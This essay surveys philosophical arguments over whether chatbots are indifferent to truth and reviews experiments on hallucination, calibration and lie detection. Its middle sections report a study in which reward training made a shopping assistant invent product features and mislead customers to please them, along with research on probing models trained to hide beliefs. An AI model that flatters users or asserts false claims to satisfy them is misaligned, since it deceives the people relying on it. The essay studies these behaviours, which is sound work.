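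Hicks, Humphries and Slater can answer part of this. In a footnote they grant that other accounts of bullshit offer valuable insight, but they restrict themselves to Frankfurt's framework. They can therefore say that a referee report may be excellent and still be bullshit in their sense, because they are describing how the model produced it. But this doesn't answer Gunkel and Coghlan's point about fine-tuning. If training has made a model responsive to the truth, its answers aren't bullshit in Frankfurt's sense either.

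### What is a chatbot designed to do?

Routledge, who teaches political theory at the University of Liverpool, denies that chatbots are indifferent to truth in the way Frankfurt meant. He reads Frankfurt's project as a moral one. Bullshitters threaten respect for the truth because they act on some other motive without regard for it, and the charge is much weaker when there is no such motive. An actor rehearsing a script doesn't care whether the lines are true, but isn't bullshitting. Routledge thinks chatbots have no such motive either. They have biases, some from their owners' politics, but a biased source isn't necessarily indifferent to truth.

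An actor rehearsing lines is not a good counterexample to the view in "ChatGPT is bullshit", because nobody takes the lines as answers to a question. Fisher's restriction to fact-seeking prompts would exclude this case without appealing to motives.

Routledge's comparison with a compass is more useful. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would call this match incidental, since they say designers built ChatGPT to be convincing. But the compass's connection with north is indirect without being incidental, because people make compasses for the very reason that the needle points that way, and would throw out one that didn't.

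Whether a chatbot resembles a compass in this respect depends on its function, so Routledge thinks philosophical models of function matter here. On one view, an artefact's function is whatever its makers intended. Wyatt quotes a 2025 statement in which OpenAI says it is working hard to make its systems "more useful and reliable". If that is sincere, accuracy is now part of ChatGPT's function, whatever the purpose of next-word prediction. On another view, an artefact's function depends on how people use it. This gives no single answer for ChatGPT, because a traveller uses it to get information and a student may use it to bluff.

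On a third view, a system's function is whatever it was selected for doing. Hicks, Humphries and Slater rely on this view in their case for hard bullshit, saying that training rewarded the imitation of human text. That is a fair description of next-word prediction, but if later training also rewarded correct answers, then by the same reasoning giving correct answers is part of the function.

OpenAI also says in its statement that standard training and evaluation "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty", which complicates this. A system that learns to guess will sometimes produce the kind of invented answer that people call bullshit. Still, a candidate who guesses in an exam usually wants to be right, but doesn't mind giving the examiner the impression of knowing the answer. That is closer to Frankfurt's deception about the speaker's enterprise than to indifference about the facts.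 Later training may therefore weaken the case for soft bullshit while leaving some of the case for hard bullshit intact, whereas "ChatGPT is bullshit" is more confident about soft bullshit than hard.

In "ChatGPT is bullshit", Hicks, Humphries and Slater mention OpenAI's plans to train models in step-by-step reasoning. They doubt that this will completely solve the problem, and say it is unclear whether the result would still be a large language model "rather than some broader form of AI". They could therefore reply by limiting their claim to models that only predict text. This would protect the argument, but it would then not apply to later versions of ChatGPT that do more than predict text.

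### Does the word help?

In Fast Company's *Why experts are using the word bullshit to describe AI's flaws*, Hicks said that the term helps consumers and regulators understand why chatbots often get things wrong. Routledge says the Glasgow philosophers also hoped it would deter students from using AI, but he thinks the term does more harm than good in universities. He says it helps "prohibitionists", who want to ban AI from assessments, and "diversionists", who want to return to supervised exams or set tasks that AI can't do yet. He would prefer teachers to show students how the tools work and how to question their answers. For this he suggests narrower words, such as "botsplaining" for confident but baseless explanations and "botlicking" for flattery.

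Routledge cites a survey in which 88 per cent of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment in 2025, up from 53 per cent in 2024. He also cites a study in which University of Reading researchers submitted AI-generated coursework for a range of modules. Markers failed to detect 94 per cent of it, and it earned grades about half a classification higher than the average student's. These figures are good evidence that bans are hard to enforce. They also aren't evidence that the word "bullshit" deterred many students, though nobody knows how many would have used AI if the word hadn't been applied to it. But they don't show that calling the output bullshit makes teaching worse.

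Some academics who use the word don't fit Routledge's description. Cao's *Don't Be Sorry, Just Declare It* (2025) calls ChatGPT the "Master Bullshit Artist of Our Time" but proposes principles for its ethical use in teaching. Flenady and Sparrow (2025), in *Cut the bullshit*, accept the Glasgow analysis and argue that universities shouldn't call AI systems tutors or collaborators, but they say a total ban is neither possible nor desirable.

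Flenady and Sparrow start from Plato's worry that written words have no one to defend them once they are separated from their author. People who assert something take on a responsibility to give reasons for it if asked. A human bullshitter neglects this responsibility, but listeners can still hold him to it. Nobody can hold a machine responsible in this way, so Flenady and Sparrow conclude that machines can't give testimony. This leaves what they call a "testimony gap", in which people treat a system's output as a report about the world but nobody answers for it. Universities often respond by telling students to check what the AI says. Flenady and Sparrow find this perverse, because students need a tutor because they can't yet assess the claims for themselves. Their companion paper, *Bullshit Universities* (2025), adds that teachers are role models, and recommends spending money on smaller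 classes.

The argument that AI tutors can't take responsibility for what they tell students is serious, but it hardly depends on Frankfurt's account of bullshit, because it would apply even to a machine that checked every sentence and was always right. It also runs into Fisher's objection. If machines can't give testimony, it is unclear how they can bullshit in the ordinary sense, since a human bullshitter gives testimony carelessly.

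*The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism*, a rebuttal of Flenady and Sparrow, objects that they confuse human intent with the "statistical, accuracy-driven nature" of generative AI. Calling the systems accuracy-driven assumes an answer to the question that divides Routledge from the Glasgow philosophers. The rebuttal also points out that for centuries people have learned from tools that aren't agents. That is true, but a textbook has named authors who can answer for it, and Flenady and Sparrow say AI lacks this. The rebuttal is more persuasive when it says that they idealize teaching, since a student in a very large class may have little chance to question the lecturer.

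Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, accepts that chatbots are bullshitters and asks whether people can learn from them anyway. If a friend who always understates how long he slept says he slept three hours, you can infer that he slept longer. You can't infer anything from a friend who picks a number without regard for the truth. But suppose a gallery visitor, trying to sound clever, says that the village behind Monet's haystacks shows both stasis and change. His companion looks carefully and sees that it does. She has learned something, and she still knows it after he confesses that he was bluffing, because she checked the painting herself.

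Landes concludes that people can use chatbots responsibly for things within their "epistemic reach", meaning those they could find out for themselves with enough time and effort. He gives computer code and moral arguments as examples. This advice is easier for experts to follow than for the students Flenady and Sparrow have in mind. A beginner can run code to see whether it works, but may need years of study to judge a summary of Kant.

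## Experiments on whether language models track the truth

Researchers can test whether a chatbot's answers change when the facts do, even if philosophers disagree about what indifference to truth consists in. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this indifference. They define a language model's beliefs as whatever it internally represents as true and its intentions as whatever outcomes it prioritizes, leaving aside whether it literally has a mind.

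### The Bullshit Index

Their Bullshit Index compares what a model tells the user with what it seems to believe. For each statement in a test, the researchers record the model's belief p, the probability from 0 to 1 that it gives to the statement being true. They also record its claim y, which is 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. The index is

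BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the point-biserial correlation between p and y. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient for cases in which one of the two quantities can only be 0 or 1:

r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(q(1 − q))

M₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it calls true, M₀ is its average belief in those it calls false, s is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it calls true. An index near 0 means the claims follow the beliefs closely, while an index near 1 means the two are almost unrelated.

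Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, which have a standard deviation of about 0.354. If it calls the first two true and the last two false, M₁ is 0.85 and M₀ is 0.15, so r is (0.7 / 0.354) × 0.5, or about 0.99. Other patterns of claims give other results:

| Claims about the four statements | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
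| True, false, true, false | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| False, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| True, true, true, false | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| True, true, true, true | Undefined | Undefined |

Liang and colleagues interpret a correlation near −1 as lying. Liars get a low index, which fits Frankfurt's account, because someone who reliably says the opposite of what he believes is paying attention to his beliefs. Honest mistakes also score low because the index doesn't measure whether the beliefs are correct.

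The last two rows of the table show weaknesses in the index. A model that answers "true" to every statement except the one it rates least likely is still guided entirely by its beliefs, but its index is only 0.35. A rise in the index may therefore mean only that the model now needs less confidence to answer "true". If a model always answers "true", the correlation cannot be calculated. This gap matters because a salesman who says yes to every question is a very clear case of bullshitting.

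### A shop assistant that learned to please

The main experiment used 1,200 imaginary shopping conversations. A customer choosing among three products can see only their prices and asks the assistant which ones have a particular feature. The assistant has a list of each product's features. Liang and colleagues wrote three versions of the cheapest product's entry, listing the feature as present, listing it as absent, or giving no information about it, which made 3,600 scenarios. The customer hopes to hear that a cheap product has the feature, so honesty and pleasing the customer sometimes conflict.

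The researchers tested two small models from Meta before and after a round of RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. Another language model read each reply and recorded what it claimed. Llama-3-8b told customers that the cheapest product had the feature in these shares of its replies:

| What the assistant's list said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
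| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The older Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. In one conversation, a customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button, but the product list didn't show whether the cheapest one had it. Before the training, the assistant replied that this was unclear. Afterwards, it replied that all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest.

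To estimate the model's beliefs, the researchers asked it separately whether the product had the feature, and used the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the facts than confused about them. Customers were happier, and more than 80 per cent of replies now got the top rating. But the assistant also did more "paltering", or misleading people with true statements, and the damage paltering did to customers' choices nearly doubled.

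Even after this training, the assistant wasn't completely indifferent to the facts. It claimed the feature about 30 percentage points more often when the product had it than when the product lacked it, down from about 76 points before the training.

The experiment used small models that were already old by 2025, and a cruder reward than a careful developer would use. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios outside the shop, paltering and three other misleading styles became only about 8 to 10 per cent more frequent, compared with 27 to 58 per cent in the shop. The measure of belief is also doubtful. The question allowed only "yes" or "no", even when the list gave the model no information, so the probability of "yes" may reflect a guess in those cases.

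An AI judge identified the misleading styles, a task that people found hard. Ten people judged each reply, and their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.03 to 0.18. The AI judge matched the majority's verdict in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, but that verdict is weak evidence when individuals agree so little. This problem affects the false assurances about products much less, because it is usually clear whether a reply says that a microwave has a button.

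### Bullshit as a matter of degree

This result doesn't obviously fit the argument in "ChatGPT is bullshit". If next-word prediction alone makes everything a chatbot writes bullshit, later training can't make it more so. But Liang and colleagues found a difference of degree, and they traced it to what the training rewarded.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that the index measures something else. They doubt that ChatGPT has beliefs it is trying to share, and without beliefs its claims have nothing to depend on. They could add that the assistant's replies were all bullshit from the start, and that the training only made more of them false. That would save their definition, but the definition would then not distinguish an assistant that admits the list doesn't give the answer from one that invents a button.

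The experiment also shows only what rewarding customer satisfaction does to a chatbot, not how a pure next-word predictor differs from a finished chatbot, because the models already answered like polite assistants before the extra training. Other rewards can have the opposite effect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which RLHF reduced errors such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

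### Training that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explain false answers without mentioning indifference. They show that next-word prediction would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen someone's birthday can't distinguish the right date from 364 wrong ones. But it has learned what sentences about birthdays look like, so it can easily produce one with a date that may well be wrong.

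They make this precise by using the model as a classifier. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and count the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. Then, apart from some usually small corrections,

rate of false output ≳ 2 × rate of misclassified statements

If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict the next word should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats capitals often. As "ChatGPT is bullshit" says, the same process produces both "Paris" and an invented date, but the model has much better evidence for "Paris".

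Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for mistakes in advance. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is greater than t. For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 3 points.

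In *The Polite Liar*, a conceptual paper with no new data, DeVilling (2025) puts more blame on RLHF. He argues that human raters prefer fluent, confident answers and mark down admissions of ignorance, so models learn to sound sure of themselves. He calls the result "structural indifference", because the reward depends on the user's impression and not on the evidence. This fits the shop well, since customers there couldn't check what the assistant told them, but it is too strong as a general claim because raters can mark down errors they notice. The benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize also reward true answers, but they score a false answer no lower than an honest "I don't know".

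### Search, tools and step-by-step reasoning

"ChatGPT is bullshit" also made factual predictions. Hicks, Humphries and Slater had seen little benefit from tools and search engines, and doubted that step-by-step reasoning would solve the problem completely. This was reasonable for the systems of 2023. Their doubt about reasoning has held up, but they were too pessimistic about such methods in general.

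Kalai and colleagues give a small example of how reasoning can help a model answer correctly. They asked DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three. The company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably reached the correct answer, one. Models receive text in chunks of several letters, so they can't easily identify individual letters without spelling the word out. Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons.

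"ChatGPT is bullshit" quoted Shah and Bender's statement that when a language model gets arithmetic right, "No reasoning is involved". Language models have since improved at mathematics. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The models had to write full proofs, and their scores reached the gold-medal standard.

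Looking things up helps a language model answer questions that it can't answer by reasoning, such as when a stranger's birthday is. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the Nature version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, counts retrieval and tool use among the effective ways to reduce false answers. But some birthdays aren't listed anywhere. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, however good search and reasoning become, but that a model can avoid inventing an answer by declining to give one.

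### Why accuracy is not enough

High accuracy doesn't refute the charge that a language model is indifferent to the truth. A flatterer who praises every meal will be right whenever the food is good, so testing him requires a bad meal. An experiment on a model likewise has to change the facts while keeping the attractive answer equally attractive. A model that isn't indifferent should then change its answer, and it should be less willing to answer when it has little evidence.

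The shop experiment provides the first kind of evidence. The Nature article has some of the second kind, from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Two small OpenAI models took the test in its usual form, and GPT-5-mini also took it with instructions to make its best guess:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
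| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the usual test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini was right on about 43 per cent of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered about another 62 per cent of the test's questions, but its share of correct answers on the whole test rose by only 5.8 percentage points. It was right on roughly one in ten of the extra questions, so the questions it had left unanswered were mostly ones it would have got wrong.

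That is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to the truth. If GPT-5-mini's replies become more cautious as its chances of being right fall, then they depend on those chances. This would be so even if the model had merely learned that "I don't know" is a likely reply to an obscure question.

Kalai and colleagues told four larger models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, how much credit they would get for not answering. These models also adjusted, declining more often as the credit rose, but not enough. When the rules were equivalent to losing three or nine points for each mistake, all four would have scored better by answering nothing.

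The researchers reduced errors a great deal with a simple check, in which each model answered twice, compared its answers and gave no answer if they disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28 to 9 per cent of the questions, while its correct answers fell from 71 to 61 per cent. The check only partly meets Fisher's demand that a system assess what it says for truth or falsity, because a model that makes the same mistake twice will pass.

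Researchers also study calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Training on feedback can make calibration worse. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated after training on next-word prediction but less so after reinforcement learning.

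DeVilling points out that calibration may not help the user. A model could answer 50 questions with 70 per cent confidence and get 35 right, yet begin every reply with "The answer is". Its probabilities would be accurate, but its wording would still be misleading. Such a model is a better candidate for hard bullshit than for soft, because it tracks the truth quite well but conceals how well it does so.

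### Signs of truth inside the model

Behaviour can't settle everything, so some researchers look inside the model. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give a philosophical reason to look, which is that a system may track the truth as a means to some other goal. They are replying to sceptics who argue that a language model can't know anything because training only teaches it to predict text. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and we still form many true beliefs, partly because they are useful. A program might likewise predict text better if it could tell true sentences from false ones. This argument undermines any quick inference from next-word prediction to indifference to the truth, but it doesn't show that models track the truth.

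Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for calling something inside a model a belief. It should be accurate on questions the model can be expected to answer correctly. It should be coherent, so that a sentence and its negation don't both count as true. It should work the same way across different subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. The last standard matters most for the debate about bullshit. A model that represented the truth but didn't use it to produce its output would closely resemble Frankfurt's orator, who may know his history perfectly well but speaks without regard for whether what he says is true.

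The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's internal activity and tries to predict whether the sentence the model is processing is true. Some early probes seemed to work well, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that they failed on sentences containing "not". On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negations. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. This is difficult to rule out because most of the facts researchers can use for testing are also widely stated online, so a probe could be detecting either property.

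Newer detectors have similar trouble. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four of them on 31 models. When a prompt told the models to lie, the detectors worked better on the more capable ones. He also tested them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Every detector that relied on internal activity or word probabilities did much worse on these models. A method that read the models' written reasoning still achieved 82 per cent balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had used such reasoning to verify the beliefs. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. This is also a reason for caution about the Bullshit Index, which infers beliefs from answer probabilities, although in the shop experiment the researchers at least knew what information the assistant had.

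It is also unclear whose beliefs a probe should detect when a model plays a conspiracy theorist. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 replies from three models playing characters with false beliefs. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when separating correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.
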